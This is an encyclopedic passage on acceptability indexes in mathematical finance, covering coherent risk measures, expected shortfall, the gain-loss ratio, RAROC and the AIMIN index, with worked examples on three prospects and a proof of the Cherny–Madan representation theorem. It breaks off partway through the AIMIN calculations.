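# Acceptability indexes: choosing among uncertain prospects with families of risk measures

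## Prospects, risk measures and the idea of an acceptability index

In mathematical finance and decision theory, an acceptability index is a function that scores the quality of a prospect, meaning an uncertain gain or loss. To build one, an analyst arranges a family of risk tests from lenient to strict. A prospect's index is the level of the strictest test it passes, and someone using the index to choose takes the prospect with the highest score. Cherny and Madan (2009), in *New Measures for Performance Evaluation*, introduced the idea to judge trading strategies. Hitaj, Mastrogiacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Metrics*, describe earlier performance ratios as heuristic tools, each with its own interpretation of risk and reward, and credit the index with bringing these ratios into one framework.

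An acceptability index combines the theory of risk measures, which dates from the late 1990s, with the much older practice of ranking investments by reward per unit of risk.

### Three prospects

A *prospect* is an uncertain gain or loss relative to doing nothing. Formally it is a bounded random variable X: there is a set of possible states of the world, each with a probability, and X gives the amount gained or lost in each state, never beyond some finite limit. In finance the usual picture is a portfolio that costs nothing to enter, because its holder borrows the purchase price, and X is what remains at the end after repayment. The *feasible set* contains the prospects among which the choice lies. Take a small one, with four equally likely states:

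| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 50 |
| B | −20 | −20 | 40 | 60 | 15 |
| C | −240 | 180 | 180 | 180 | 75 |

C has the best average and B has the mildest worst case. A sits between them on both counts.

Some choices can be made without a theory of risk. X *dominates* Y in the first order if, for every amount t, X has at least as high a probability as Y of paying more than t. Anyone who prefers more money to less can then drop Y. X dominates Y if it pays at least as much in every state, but it can also dominate without doing so. When the states are equally likely, we can check for dominance by sorting each prospect's payoffs and comparing them place by place. Here no prospect dominates another, because in every pair one is ahead on the three best outcomes and behind on the worst.

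The classical answer to such trade-offs is expected utility. The chooser picks the X that maximises

E[u(w + X)],

where w is present wealth and u is an increasing function that converts wealth into utility. A concave u, one that flattens as wealth grows, expresses aversion to risk. The ranking of A, B and C then depends on u, which few people could write down for themselves. Risk measures start from a more practical question: how much cash would make this prospect tolerable?

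### Value at risk and expected shortfall

A *risk measure* ρ gives the smallest sure amount that the holder must add to a prospect X to make it acceptable. If ρ(X) ≤ 0, the prospect is already acceptable, and the holder could withdraw up to −ρ(X) and keep it acceptable.

Banks long relied on *value at risk*, or VaR. The VaR of X at level p is the negative of the p-quantile of X, or more exactly the smallest r for which the probability that X + r falls below zero is at most p. For A at p = 30%, the one losing state has a probability of 25%, which is below p. The holder could withdraw 50, since state 2 would then pay exactly zero and the probability of a loss would still be 25%. Withdrawing any more would raise that probability to 50%. The VaR of A at 30% is therefore −50, so A passes with a margin of 50. The margin would be the same if the loss in state 1 were 100,000.

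*Expected shortfall* (ES), also known as tail value at risk, is the average loss over the worst fraction p of outcomes. For A at 30%, that fraction consists of all of state 1, which has a probability of 25%, and 5 percentage points of state 2. The average loss is (25 × 100 − 5 × 50) / 30 = 75. A fails this test, and its holder would have to add 75 to make it acceptable.

VaR has another defect besides ignoring the size of rare losses. Heath, in a talk titled *Coherent Measures of Risk*, objected that it can discourage diversification and that a firm cannot use it to divide a risk limit among its activities. Prospect C shows the first problem. Let C′ be (180, −240, 180, 180), which has the loss in state 2 instead of state 1. Each has a VaR of −180 at 30%. Someone who holds half of each gets (−30, −30, 180, 180), whose worst loss is 30 instead of 240. But this blend loses money half the time,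 so its VaR is +30, and diversifying has turned an acceptable position into an unacceptable one by this measure. ES correctly falls, from 170 for C alone to 30 for the blend.

### Coherent risk measures

Heath was one of the four people who turned such complaints into a definition. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a sensible risk measure should have, and called a measure with all four *coherent*:

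- **Monotonicity.** If X ≤ Y in every state, then ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y). A prospect that never pays less than another is no riskier.
- **Translation invariance.** ρ(X + k) = ρ(X) − k for any sure amount k. Ten units of cash lower the requirement by exactly ten, and this is why ρ is itself a sum of money. A has an ES of 75 at 30%, so A + 75 has an ES of zero.
- **Positive homogeneity.** ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for every λ > 0. Twice the position needs twice the cash.
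- **Subadditivity.** ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y). Pooling two positions never takes more cash than holding them apart.

VaR has the first three properties but not the fourth, because C + C′ has a VaR of 60, against −360 for the two taken separately. ES has all four. The third is the most open to dispute, because a very large position can be disproportionately hard to exit. The later convex and star-shaped risk measures relax it.

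Every risk measure ρ has an *acceptance set*, the collection of all prospects X with ρ(X) ≤ 0. If the measure has the cash property, the set also determines the measure, since ρ(X) is the smallest amount m that brings X + m into the set. If the measure is coherent, the set contains every prospect that never loses. It is also a convex cone, which means that it contains every positive multiple of its members and the sum of any two of them.

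Eberlein and Madan (2009), in *Maximally Acceptable Portfolios*, connect these cones to expected utility. An investor with utility u and random wealth W accepts X when E[u(W + X)] ≥ E[u(W)]. These prospects typically form a convex set that includes every prospect that cannot lose money. A manager who wants the consent of many investors keeps only the prospects that all of them accept, which again form a convex set. When trades are small enough that only their direction matters, a cone is the natural model.

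Coherent measures also have a second description, and for acceptability indexes it is the more useful one. Choose a set 𝒟 of probability measures, that is, of alternative weightings of the same states, and let

ρ(X) = the largest value of E_Q[−X] over all Q in 𝒟.

In words, the risk of X is its largest expected loss over a set 𝒟 of scenarios. Bielecki, Cialenco and Zhang (2010), in *Dynamic Coherent Acceptability Indices and their Applications to Finance*, recall the theorem that a risk measure is coherent exactly when it has this form for some 𝒟. Artzner and colleagues proved it for finitely many states, and others extended it to general probability spaces, where the theorem also requires a continuity condition.

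One direction follows from the properties of expected loss. Under a single fixed Q, the expected loss falls as payoffs rise, drops by k when the holder adds k, doubles when the position doubles, and adds up across positions. Taking the largest value over many Qs preserves the first three properties but weakens the fourth to subadditivity, because the Q that is worst for X need not be the worst for Y. The converse uses the fact that a closed convex cone is the intersection of the half-spaces that contain it. Since the cone of acceptable prospects contains every prospect that never loses, each of those half-spaces corresponds to a set of nonnegative weights on the states, which become probabilities when rescaled to sum to one.

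For ES at level p, the set 𝒟 contains every Q that multiplies the original probability of any event by at most 1/p. At 30%, no state in the example can have a probability above 25% / 0.3, or five-sixths. The worst Q for A puts five-sixths on the loss of 100 and one-sixth on the gain of 50, which gives an expected loss of 75, as before.

Varying p turns ES into a scale of tests, from the plain average to the worst case. At p = 100%, only the original probabilities qualify, and the ES of A is −50, the negative of its average. At p = 25% or below, all the weight can go on state 1, and the ES is 100. A smaller p admits more scenarios, which can raise the largest expected loss but never lower it, so the test becomes stricter and the acceptance set smaller.

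### Why reward-to-risk ratios needed repair

Investors had meanwhile been ranking prospects by the Sharpe ratio, which William Sharpe introduced in 1966. It is the mean return in excess of the riskless rate, divided by the standard deviation. For prospects measured against doing nothing, it is the mean divided by the standard deviation, which is about 0.53 for A, 0.42 for B and 0.41 for C. The case for it comes from Harry Markowitz's portfolio theory. If investors care only about the mean and variance of their returns, they should find the portfolio with the best Sharpe ratio and mix it with a riskless asset in whatever proportion they prefer. Caring only about mean and variance is reasonable when returns are normally distributed, because the two together determine the whole distribution.

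Outside that case, the Sharpe ratio can rank a better prospect below a worse one. Suppose prospect A pays 1 or 5 with equal probability, and prospect B pays 1 or 2 with equal probability. A pays at least as much as B in both states and more in one of them. But A has an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, for a ratio of 1.5, while B has an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, for a ratio of 3. The extra gain of 3 in the good state halves the ratio because the standard deviation treats outcomes above the average as risk, just like outcomes below it.

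Zhitlukhin (2018), in *Monotone Sharpe ratios and related measures of investment performance*, gives an example in which an investor raises the Sharpe ratio by discarding money. If a payoff X is normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 1, its Sharpe ratio is 1. Discarding everything X pays above 1 raises the ratio to about 1.03. Zhitlukhin therefore defines a new ratio as the highest Sharpe ratio that can be reached by discarding part of the payoff, so discarding more cannot increase it.

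A related drawback, listed in *Dynamic quasi-concave performance measures* (2012), is that the ratio may seriously underestimate arbitrage, a gain with no possibility of loss. The prospect (1, 5) is an arbitrage with a ratio of 1.5. A gamble that wins 0.10 with probability 95% and otherwise loses 0.01 has a higher ratio, about 3.9, though its best outcome is a tenth of the arbitrage's worst.

The Sharpe ratio can also be gamed. Someone who sells put options with strike prices far below the market price, which amounts to insuring other people against a crash, collects steady small premiums and occasionally takes a very large loss. Eberlein and Madan point out that such sales can raise the ratio while lowering expected utility.

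Analysts responded with replacements, mostly by changing the denominator so that only losses count. The gain-loss ratio divides the average outcome by the mean loss, and RAROC, the risk-adjusted return on capital, divides it by a risk measure. Zhitlukhin cites surveys that together list more than a hundred performance measures. Kováčová, Rudloff and Cialenco (2020) observe in *Acceptability Maximization* that with so many available, the question becomes which properties a measure should have. Cherny and Madan answered it by laying down axioms, including monotonicity, as Artzner and colleagues had done for risk. Cialenco (2010) notes in *Dynamic Coherent Acceptability Indices* that the gain-loss ratio and RAROC satisfy these axioms, but the Sharpe ratio does not.

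### Grading prospects by stress

Cherny and Madan proposed grading a prospect by how much stress it can withstand, rather than by a ratio. Stress here means shifting probability towards the bad outcomes. The grade is the level of stress beyond which the prospect's average, recomputed with the shifted probabilities, turns negative. Each level of stress corresponds to a set 𝒟 of scenarios, and a higher level means a larger set and so a stricter coherent risk measure. Cherny and Madan proved that the indexes satisfying their axioms are exactly those that arise in this way, provided that the grades have no upper limit.

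Eberlein and Madan (2009), in *Hedge Fund Performance*, give a version of this stress that needs only arithmetic. They draw n independent outcomes from the prospect instead of one and keep the lowest. The prospect is acceptable at n if the average of that lowest draw is positive (at least zero in their formal definition).

With two draws from A, the lower one is the worst outcome with probability 7/16, the second worst with 5/16, the third worst with 3/16 and the best with 1/16. Its average is (−700 + 250 + 300 + 150) / 16 = 0, so A just passes. With three draws, the average of the lowest is about −30, and A fails. B's average falls from 15 with one draw to −3.75 with two, and C's falls from 75 to −3.75. A ranks first, as it did on the Sharpe ratio, but for a different reason, and C's large average does not rank it above B. Whole numbers of draws measure stress crudely, and a usable index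 needs a continuous scale.

A prospect that never loses passes every test, because no reweighting of nonnegative payoffs can produce a negative average, so its index is infinite. The index therefore avoids the Sharpe ratio's mistake of ranking (1, 2) above (1, 5), but it is infinite for both and doesn't show that (1, 5) is better. A prospect and its double also tie, as they do under the Sharpe ratio. A chooser needs some other way to break these ties.

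In their portfolio paper, Eberlein and Madan distinguish the level of stress from a person's degree of risk aversion. Risk aversion is an input to the choice and can be arbitrarily high, whereas the highest attainable stress level results from the choice and is limited by the available prospects. Stress also changes the probabilities and leaves the value of money alone, whereas utility does the reverse. Preferences enter earlier, when the analyst chooses the pattern of stress. Under the lowest-of-n rule, for instance, the weight on a disaster can grow by a factor of at most n, which Eberlein and Madan consider too lenient towards large losses because many investors would give a disaster more weight than that.

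## Building an index from a family of risk measures

To build an acceptability index, an analyst takes a family of risk measures ρ_x, one for each level x > 0, that becomes stricter as x rises. In symbols, ρ_x(X) ≥ ρ_y(X) whenever x ≥ y, so a prospect never needs less cash at a higher level than at a lower one. The analyst tests the prospect X at each level, counts a pass wherever ρ_x(X) ≤ 0, and sets

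α(X) = sup{x > 0 : ρ_x(X) ≤ 0}.

Here sup, the supremum, is the upper end of the set of levels a prospect passes. A prospect that fails at one level also fails at every higher level, so the levels it passes run without a gap from just above 0 up to α(X). A prospect that passes at every level has an infinite index, and one that passes at none has an index of 0 by the convention sup ∅ = 0.

### Prospect A under expected shortfall

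Expected shortfall supplies such a family, since a smaller tail fraction p makes the test stricter. Kováčová and colleagues set p = 1/(1 + x). Prospect A, which pays −100, 50, 100 or 150 with equal probability, gives these results:

| Level x | Tail fraction p | ES of A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | −25 | passes |
| 0.6 | 62.5% | 0 | just passes |
| 1 | 50% | 25 | fails |
| 3 | 25% | 100 | fails |

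We find the break-even level by adding up A's payoffs from the worst upwards, each multiplied by its probability, until the total reaches zero. State 1 contributes −25 and state 2 contributes 12.5, which leaves −12.5. State 3 pays 100, so 12.5 of its 25 percentage points bring the total to zero. The tail that breaks even is 25% + 25% + 12.5% = 62.5% of the distribution, and 1/(1 + x) = 0.625 gives x = 0.6. For levels between 1/3 and 1, the ES of A is 62.5x − 37.5, which is negative below 0.6 and positive above it, so α(A) = 0.6.

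The calculation did not use A's payoff in state 4. A would still score 0.6 if that state paid 100,000 instead of 150. Kováčová and colleagues consider this insensitivity to large gains a notable drawback of the ES index.

The number 0.6 also depends on how the analyst labels the levels. Cherny and Filipović (2011), in *Concave Distortion Semigroups*, label the same tests by −ln p, which gives A an index of 0.47. Any continuous, strictly increasing relabelling leaves the ranking of prospects unchanged. The logarithmic labels are convenient because distorting the probabilities by s and then by t is the same as distorting them by s + t.

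### The four axioms

The construction starts from risk measures and ends with a score. Cherny and Madan started from the score. They required four properties of it, and an index that has all four is a *coherent* acceptability index:

- **Monotonicity.** If X ≤ Y in every state, then α(X) ≤ α(Y).
- **Scale invariance.** α(λX) = α(X) for every λ > 0.
- **Quasi-concavity.** If X and Y both score at least x, so does every blend λX + (1 − λ)Y with λ between 0 and 1.
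- **Fatou property.** If the prospects X₁, X₂, … stay within a common bound, converge to X and each score at least x, then X scores at least x.

Scale invariance means that the index depends on the direction of a trade but not its size, which is a separate decision. Quasi-concavity means that a blend never scores lower than its lowest-scoring ingredient, though it can score far higher. Let A* be A with its states in reverse order, so that it pays 150, 100, 50 and −100. A and A* each score 0.6 on the ES index. Half of each pays 25, 75, 75 and 25, which never loses and so has an infinite index. Cherny and Filipović state the same axiom for the sum X + Y. The two versions agree under scale invariance because the sum is twice the equal blend.

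An index without the Fatou property can behave strangely, although Bielecki and colleagues describe the property as a technicality. For example, an index that gives an infinite score to any prospect whose payoff stays above some positive amount, and 0 to everything else, satisfies the other three axioms. With two states, it gives the prospect (1/n, 1) an infinite score for every n. As n grows, these prospects approach (0, 1), which scores 0 even though it never loses money and may gain.

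### The theorem and its proof

Cherny and Madan proved that an index with no upper limit on its scores satisfies the four axioms exactly when the formula above produces it from an increasing family of coherent risk measures with the Fatou property. This property means that if bounded prospects X_n converge to X and each X_n needs at most m in cash, then X also needs at most m. In *Star-shaped acceptability indexes*, Righi (2021) proves a more general result and derives this one from it. The argument below follows the same route.

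**From the index to the family.** Suppose that α satisfies the axioms. For each level x, let 𝒜_x be the set of prospects that score at least x. A higher x gives a smaller set. Now define

ρ_x(X) = inf{m : α(X + m) ≥ x},

the least cash that raises the score of X to x. In the table, for instance, the ES of A at level 1 is 25, and A + 25 pays −75, 75, 125 and 175. Its worst half averages zero, so its index is exactly 1.

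We first check that ρ_x(X) is finite. Since scores have no upper limit, some prospect scores at least x. That prospect never pays more than some positive constant c, so by monotonicity the sure amount c also scores at least x. By scale invariance, so does every positive sure amount. Adding enough cash to any bounded X lifts it above a positive sure amount, which raises its score to at least x.

There must also be a limit to how much cash the holder can take out, and the four axioms do not quite guarantee one. If a sure loss of 1 scored at least x, then every sure loss would, by scale invariance, and the test at level x would accept every bounded prospect, by monotonicity. One plus the gain-loss ratio, for example, satisfies the four axioms but gives sure losses a score of 1. Righi requires separately that sure losses score 0, and the proof needs that condition here.

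The properties of a coherent risk measure now follow one by one:

- If X ≤ Y, any cash that raises X to level x also raises Y to it, by monotonicity of α. So Y needs no more cash than X.
- If the holder already has k in cash, the amount still missing falls by k. This translation property comes from the definition of ρ_x and uses no axiom.
- By scale invariance, X + m scores at least x exactly when λX + λm does. So λX needs λ times the cash.
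- If X + m and Y + n both score at least x, so does their equal blend, by quasi-concavity. By scale invariance so does their sum, X + Y + m + n. Pooling X and Y therefore never takes more cash than holding them apart.

The family is increasing in x because 𝒜_x shrinks as x grows, so a prospect needs at least as much added cash to enter it. Each ρ_x has the Fatou property because α does. If α(X_n + m) ≥ x for every n, then the limit X + m also satisfies α(X + m) ≥ x.

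It remains to show that this family gives back the original index. Let m_n be amounts that each suffice for X at level x and that shrink towards ρ_x(X). Every X + m_n scores at least x, so by the Fatou property X + ρ_x(X) does too. If ρ_x(X) ≤ 0, then X pays at least as much as X + ρ_x(X), so X also scores at least x. Conversely, if X scores at least x, it needs no added cash, so ρ_x(X) ≤ 0. Therefore ρ_x(X) ≤ 0 exactly when α(X) ≥ x, and the supremum of the levels x at which X passes this test is α(X).

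The strange index in the last section shows how this step fails without the Fatou property. Under that index, (0, 1) is acceptable only after some cash is added, but any positive amount is enough, so the infimum is 0. The rebuilt index would therefore accept (0, 1) at every level, whereas the original gave it a value of 0.

Now suppose that the ρ_x are coherent, increase with x and have the Fatou property, and define α by the formula. If α(X) ≥ z, then X passes the test at every level x < z, because it passes the test at some level above x and, since the family is increasing, the test at x is no stricter.

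Monotonicity of the risk measures gives monotonicity of the index: if X ≤ Y, then ρ_x(Y) ≤ ρ_x(X), and Y passes every test that X passes. Positive homogeneity gives scale invariance, since ρ_x(λX) = λρ_x(X) has the same sign as ρ_x(X). For quasi-concavity, let X and Y both score at least z. At any level x < z,

ρ_x(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≤ λρ_x(X) + (1 − λ)ρ_x(Y) ≤ 0,

where the first inequality combines subadditivity with positive homogeneity. The blend passes every test below z, so it scores at least z. The Fatou property carries over in the same way: if every X_n passes the test at x, so does X.

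At every level x, ρ_x(1) = −1, so a sure gain of 1 has an infinite score and the index has no upper limit. A sure loss of 1 scores 0 because ρ_x(−1) = 1.

An index can fail to be quasi-concave when its risk measures are not subadditive. VaR at p = 1/(1 + x) also gives an increasing family, but VaR is not subadditive, and an index built from it depends only on the probability of a loss. Prospect C and its rearrangement C′ each lose a quarter of the time and score 3, but a portfolio of half C and half C′ loses half the time and scores 1.

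The match between indexes and families is not quite one-to-one. Rebuilding the family from the index gives, at level x, the limit of the original requirements as the level rises to x. If the original requirement jumps at x, the rebuilt one can differ there, although both families produce the same index. Kováčová and colleagues avoid this in their multi-period version by requiring a family without such jumps.

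Later authors kept the construction but weakened scale invariance or quasi-concavity, using convex or star-shaped risk measures instead of coherent ones. Hitaj and colleagues trace this work.

### Shifting the probabilities

Every coherent risk measure is a largest expected loss over a set of scenarios, as the previous section explained. On general probability spaces, *Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures* (2024) identifies the Fatou property as the condition that allows those scenarios to be ordinary probability measures. Let 𝒟_x be the scenario set for ρ_x. Then ρ_x(X) ≤ 0 means that X has a nonnegative average under every Q in 𝒟_x, and the index becomes

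α(X) = sup{x : E_Q[X] ≥ 0 for every Q in 𝒟_x}.

Let 𝒟_x contain every probability measure Q under which all the prospects in 𝒜_x have nonnegative averages. These sets grow with x because 𝒜_x contains fewer prospects at higher levels, which leaves fewer conditions for Q to meet. Bielecki and colleagues state the theorem in this form. By their convention, a test with an empty scenario set accepts every prospect, which also accommodates indexes like one plus the gain-loss ratio.

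This is Cherny and Madan's grading by stress in exact form. For the ES index, the cap of 1/p on how far a scenario may multiply any probability is now 1 + x. At x = 0.6, no state of the example can have more than 1.6 × 25% = 40%. The worst such Q for A gives the lowest payoff as much weight as the cap allows, then the next lowest, until the weights add up to 100%:

| State | Payoff of A | Original probability | Worst weight at x = 0.6 | Contribution |
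|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 25% | 40% | −40 |
| 2 | 50 | 25% | 40% | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 25% | 20% | 20 |
| 4 | 150 | 25% | 0% | 0 |

The contributions add up to zero. At x = 0.7 the cap is 42.5%, the weights become 42.5%, 42.5%, 15% and 0%, and the average is −6.25.

An index of 0.6 means that A's average stays nonnegative as long as no state's probability rises by more than 60%. Someone who suspects that a crash is 50% more likely than estimated could still accept A on this test. The cap limits only increases, so a state's probability can fall to zero, which is why the gain in state 4 drops out.

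Each prospect has its own worst scenario. For A*, the weights are reversed, with 0% on state 1 and 40% on each of states 3 and 4. Eberlein and Madan write the change of probabilities as an explicit function of each payoff's rank in the prospect's own distribution. For A, the factors from worst payoff to best are 1.6, 1.6, 0.8 and 0. No single reweighting of the states would reproduce the index as an ordinary average.

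The index is closely related to a model in decision theory, the maxmin expected utility of Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in which a person has a set of probability measures and judges each option by its lowest expected utility over the set. *Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures* connects this model with coherent risk measures. When utility equals money, an option passes the test at level x exactly when its lowest expected payoff over 𝒟_x is at least zero. The maxmin model compares options by their lowest values over a fixed set, while the index enlarges the set until an option's lowest expected payoff falls below zero.

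### Further properties

Cherny and Madan discuss four more properties that they consider desirable but do not require. The ES index has all of them, but other coherent indexes can lack some.

*Law invariance* requires that two prospects with the same probability distribution have the same index. It rules out indexes that treat some states as special. Suppose an analyst stresses only state 1, whose probability at level x can rise from 25% to as much as 25% × (1 + x), up to 100%, while the other three states share the rest equally. These scenario sets grow with x, so the index satisfies the four axioms. A's average reaches zero when state 1 has a probability of 50%, so A has an index of 1. A* has the same distribution as A, including a 25% chance of losing 100, but its index is infinite because it gains 150 in state 1.

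Whether that is a fault depends on who is choosing. Anyone whose other holdings do badly in state 1 has good reason to prefer A*. Eberlein and Madan concede that law invariance is not ideal, but point out that expected utility and the usual performance ratios are also law invariant.

*Consistency with second-order dominance* requires that Y score at least as high as X whenever Y dominates X in the second order, meaning that E[u(Y)] ≥ E[u(X)] for every increasing concave utility function u. The property reflects risk aversion, since it rules out indexes that reward spreading payoffs apart around the same average. Moving 50 from state 2 of A to state 3 gives (−100, 0, 150, 150). The average is still 50, but the ES index falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The ES index is consistent in general, because Y dominates X in the second order exactly when the ES of Y is no higher than that of X at every p.

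Righi notes that law-invariant, quasi-concave indexes respect this order on probability spaces without atoms, in which events of any probability exist. A law-invariant coherent index therefore already has the second property. But a higher index does not establish dominance, as Eberlein and Madan stress. For the ES index, this is because the score depends only on where the ES crosses zero.

*Arbitrage consistency* requires the index to be infinite if and only if the prospect never loses. Any index built from scenario sets is infinite for prospects that never lose. The "only if" condition rules out the index that stresses only state 1, because that index gives A* an infinite score even though A* can lose. The ES index meets this condition because, once p is smaller than the probability of a loss, the tail consists entirely of losses and the prospect fails.

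*Expectation consistency* requires an index of 0 for prospects with a negative average and above 0 for those with a positive average. The first requirement follows from second-order consistency, given that sure losses score 0. The sure amount E[X] dominates X, so if E[X] is negative, X can score no higher than a sure loss.

The second requirement rules out scales that start too strictly. If an analyst set p = 1/(2 + x), every test would cover less than half of the distribution. A has an ES of 25 at 50%, so despite its average gain of 50 it would fail every test and score 0, the same as prospects that lose money on average.

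Cherny and Filipović study indexes that, like the ES index, reweight outcomes by their rank from worst to best. All such indexes are law invariant and consistent with second-order dominance. They are expectation consistent exactly when the weights at level zero equal the original probabilities, and arbitrage consistent exactly when all the weight moves to the worst outcomes as the level rises without limit. Cherny and Filipović conclude that these conditions barely narrow the choice, because many families of weights satisfy them.

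## Standard indexes and how their rankings differ

Every coherent index comes from an increasing family of coherent risk measures, and different families can rank the same prospects differently. Among prospects A, B and C, C ranks first on the ES index, A on the gain-loss ratio and B on RAROC. The rankings differ because each family has its own way of spreading extra probability over the bad outcomes as the level rises.

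### The ES index

The ES index, which Kováčová and colleagues call AIT, is 1/p* − 1, where p* is the fraction of the distribution at which a prospect's tail breaks even. A, with p* at 62.5%, scores 0.6. The other two work out in the same way:

- **B.** States 1 and 2 contribute −5 each, and state 3 contributes 40 × 25% = 10. The total reaches zero at p* = 75%, which gives 0.33.
- **C.** State 1 contributes −60. The other states pay 180, so 33.3 percentage points of them make up the 60. The total reaches zero at p* = 58.3%, which gives 0.71.

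The score depends on how much of the distribution is losses and how quickly the next-lowest outcomes offset them. Payoffs beyond p* have no effect. Because losses make up P(X < 0) of the distribution, the score stays below 1/P(X < 0) − 1. B loses half the time, so its score could never reach 1, even if its losses were tiny and its gains enormous.

### The gain-loss ratio

The gain-loss ratio is

GLR(X) = E[X]⁺ / E[X⁻],

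the average payoff divided by the mean loss. Here E[X]⁺ is the average if it is positive and zero otherwise, and X⁻ is the size of the loss, or zero when there is none. The ratio is infinite for a prospect that never loses. Rossello (2022), in *Performance measurement with expectiles*, credits it to Bernardo and Ledoit, who proposed it in 2000 as an alternative to the Sharpe ratio.

A's average is 50 and its mean loss is 100 × 25% = 25, so its GLR is 2. B's GLR is 15/10 = 1.5, and C's is 75/60 = 1.25.

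The risk measures behind this index are based on *expectiles*. The q-expectile of X is the number e that satisfies

q E[(X − e)⁺] = (1 − q) E[(X − e)⁻].

The expectile e is an asymmetric average that equals the ordinary mean at q = 1/2. At a lower q, a shortfall below e counts more than an equal excess above it. The risk measure is −e, which is coherent for q up to 1/2. At level x the family uses q = 1/(2 + x), so a shortfall counts 1 + x times as much as an excess. At level 1, the expectile of A is 20, because the excesses of 30, 80 and 130 add up to 240, which is twice the shortfall of 120. A therefore passes with a margin of 20. At level 2 the expectile is zero, so A just passes.

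A quicker test is to check whether E[−X] + x E[X⁻] ≤ 0, which holds exactly when the prospect X has a GLR of at least x. Kováčová and colleagues point out that this expression is not a risk measure, because adding cash does not lower it by the same amount. At x = 1, it equals −25 for A and −37.5 for A + 10, so adding 10 in cash lowers it by 12.5.

The scenarios, which Cialenco gives explicitly, may be the easiest way to see what the ratio measures. Each scenario multiplies the probability of each state by a factor between 1 and 1 + x, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The worst scenario uses 1 + x for every losing state and 1 for every other state. For A at x = 2, the factors are 3, 1, 1 and 1, so the probabilities become 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, and the average is −50 + 300/6 = 0.

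All losses get the same factor, so a 1% chance of losing 5,000 counts the same as a 50% chance of losing 100. All gains also share one factor, so each gain adds to the score in proportion to its size and probability.

#### The two gain-loss ratios

The name gain-loss ratio is also often used for E[X⁺]/E[X⁻], the mean gain divided by the mean loss. Since E[X] = E[X⁺] − E[X⁻], this ratio exceeds GLR by 1 for any prospect with a positive average. It is 3 for A, 2.5 for B and 2.25 for C. So if at least one feasible prospect has a positive average, both ratios rank the same prospect first.

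GLR and E[X⁺]/E[X⁻] differ for prospects that lose money on average. GLR gives them all 0, whereas E[X⁺]/E[X⁻] still ranks them between 0 and 1, and there it fails quasi-concavity. For example, with two equally likely states, a bet that pays (1, −2) and another that pays (−2, 1) each have a mean gain of 0.5 and a mean loss of 1, for a ratio of 0.5. Holding half of each loses 0.5 for certain, so diversifying lowers the ratio to 0.

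The general argument starts from rewriting E[X⁺]/E[X⁻] ≥ k as

E[X] ≥ (k − 1) E[X⁻].

The average of a blend is the blend of the averages, but its mean loss is at most the blend of the mean losses, because gains on one prospect can offset losses on the other. When k is at least 1, a smaller mean loss never makes the condition harder to meet, so a blend of two prospects that meet it also meets it. When k is below 1, the factor k − 1 is negative, so a smaller mean loss makes the condition harder to meet. GLR applies the condition only with k = 1 + x, which exceeds 1.

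The risk measures change at the same point. Righi notes that E[X⁺]/E[X⁻] corresponds to expectiles at level 1/(1 + x). When x < 1, this level is above 1/2 and the risk measure is not convex.

### RAROC

Risk-adjusted return on capital divides the average by the value of a fixed coherent risk measure π:

RAROC(X) = E[X]⁺ / π(X),

with an infinite score if π(X) ≤ 0. Take π to be the worst possible loss, which for these prospects is also the ES at any tail fraction up to 25%. Then A scores 50/100 = 0.50, B scores 15/20 = 0.75 and C scores 75/240 = 0.31.

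The family behind RAROC mixes the average loss with the fixed risk measure:

ρ_x(X) = E[−X] / (1 + x) + x π(X) / (1 + x).

Multiplying ρ_x(X) ≤ 0 by 1 + x gives x π(X) ≤ E[X], which is the same as a ratio of at least x. As x rises, ρ_x puts more weight on π(X) and less on the average loss, so the family is increasing as long as π(X) is never below the average loss. This holds for ES and for the worst loss. For A at x = 0.5, ρ_x(A) = −50 × 2/3 + 100 × 1/3 = 0.

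With the worst loss as π, RAROC depends only on a prospect's average and worst payoffs. C would score the same if its three gains were 0, 0 and 540.

The choice of π matters at least as much as the choice of RAROC itself. The next table keeps the averages and changes only the tail fraction of the ES in the denominator:

| Denominator | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ES at 25% (worst loss) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
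| ES at 50% | 2.00 | 0.75 | 2.50 |
| ES at 60% | 12.00 | 1.50 | infinite |

Moving from a 25% tail to a 50% tail reverses the whole order. C's worst 60% of outcomes average a gain of 5, so at 60% the index is infinite even though C can lose 240. RAROC with ES in the denominator is not arbitrage consistent, because its tests never become stricter than that one ES. A smaller tail fraction makes this problem rarer but still possible. Kováčová and colleagues use ES at 1%, which would give an infinite score to a prospect that loses 240 once in a thousand times and otherwise gains 180. Putting the worst loss in the denominator avoids the problem.

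Some versions of RAROC use other denominators. Cherny and Filipović define it with value at risk, which makes it fail the axioms. Rossello proposes dividing by an expectile risk measure. With the expectile at q = 1/10, the risks of A, B and C are 50, 13 and 135, and the ratios are 1.00, 1.15 and 0.56, which gives the same order as the worst loss. By the convention above, this ratio becomes infinite once a prospect's GLR reaches 1/q − 2, which is 8 here.

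### AIMIN: the lowest of several draws

Cherny and Madan introduced four new indexes along with their axioms. One of them, AIMIN, is the continuous version of the lowest-of-n rule. A prospect's AIMIN is one less than the largest number of independent draws whose expected minimum is still nonnegative. The expected minimum of two draws from A is exactly zero, so its AIMIN is 1.

To extend the rule to fractions of a draw, let F(t) be the probability that the prospect pays at most t. The lowest of n draws exceeds t only if all n of them do, which has probability (1 − F(t))ⁿ. The lowest draw therefore has the distribution function 1 − (1 − F(t))ⁿ, and this formula makes sense for any n ≥ 1. With n = 1 + x, the test at level x replaces F by ψ(F), where

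ψ(y) = 1 − (1 − y)^(1+x),

and asks whether the average is still nonnegative. A function like ψ, which rises from 0 to 1 and curves downwards, is a *concave distortion*. An index built from a family of them is a distortion index.

For equally likely payoffs, it is easiest to build up the expected minimum in steps. B always pays at least −20. The lowest of n draws pays 60 more than that if every draw falls in state 3 or 4, which has probability (1/2)ⁿ, and another 20 if every draw falls in state 4, which has probability (1/4)ⁿ. Setting the expected minimum to zero for B, and for C by the same reasoning, gives these conditions:

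- **B:** −20 + 60(1/2)ⁿ + 20(1/4)ⁿ = 0. Writing u for (1/2)ⁿ turns this into u² + 3u − 1 = 0, so u = 0.303 and n = 1.72.
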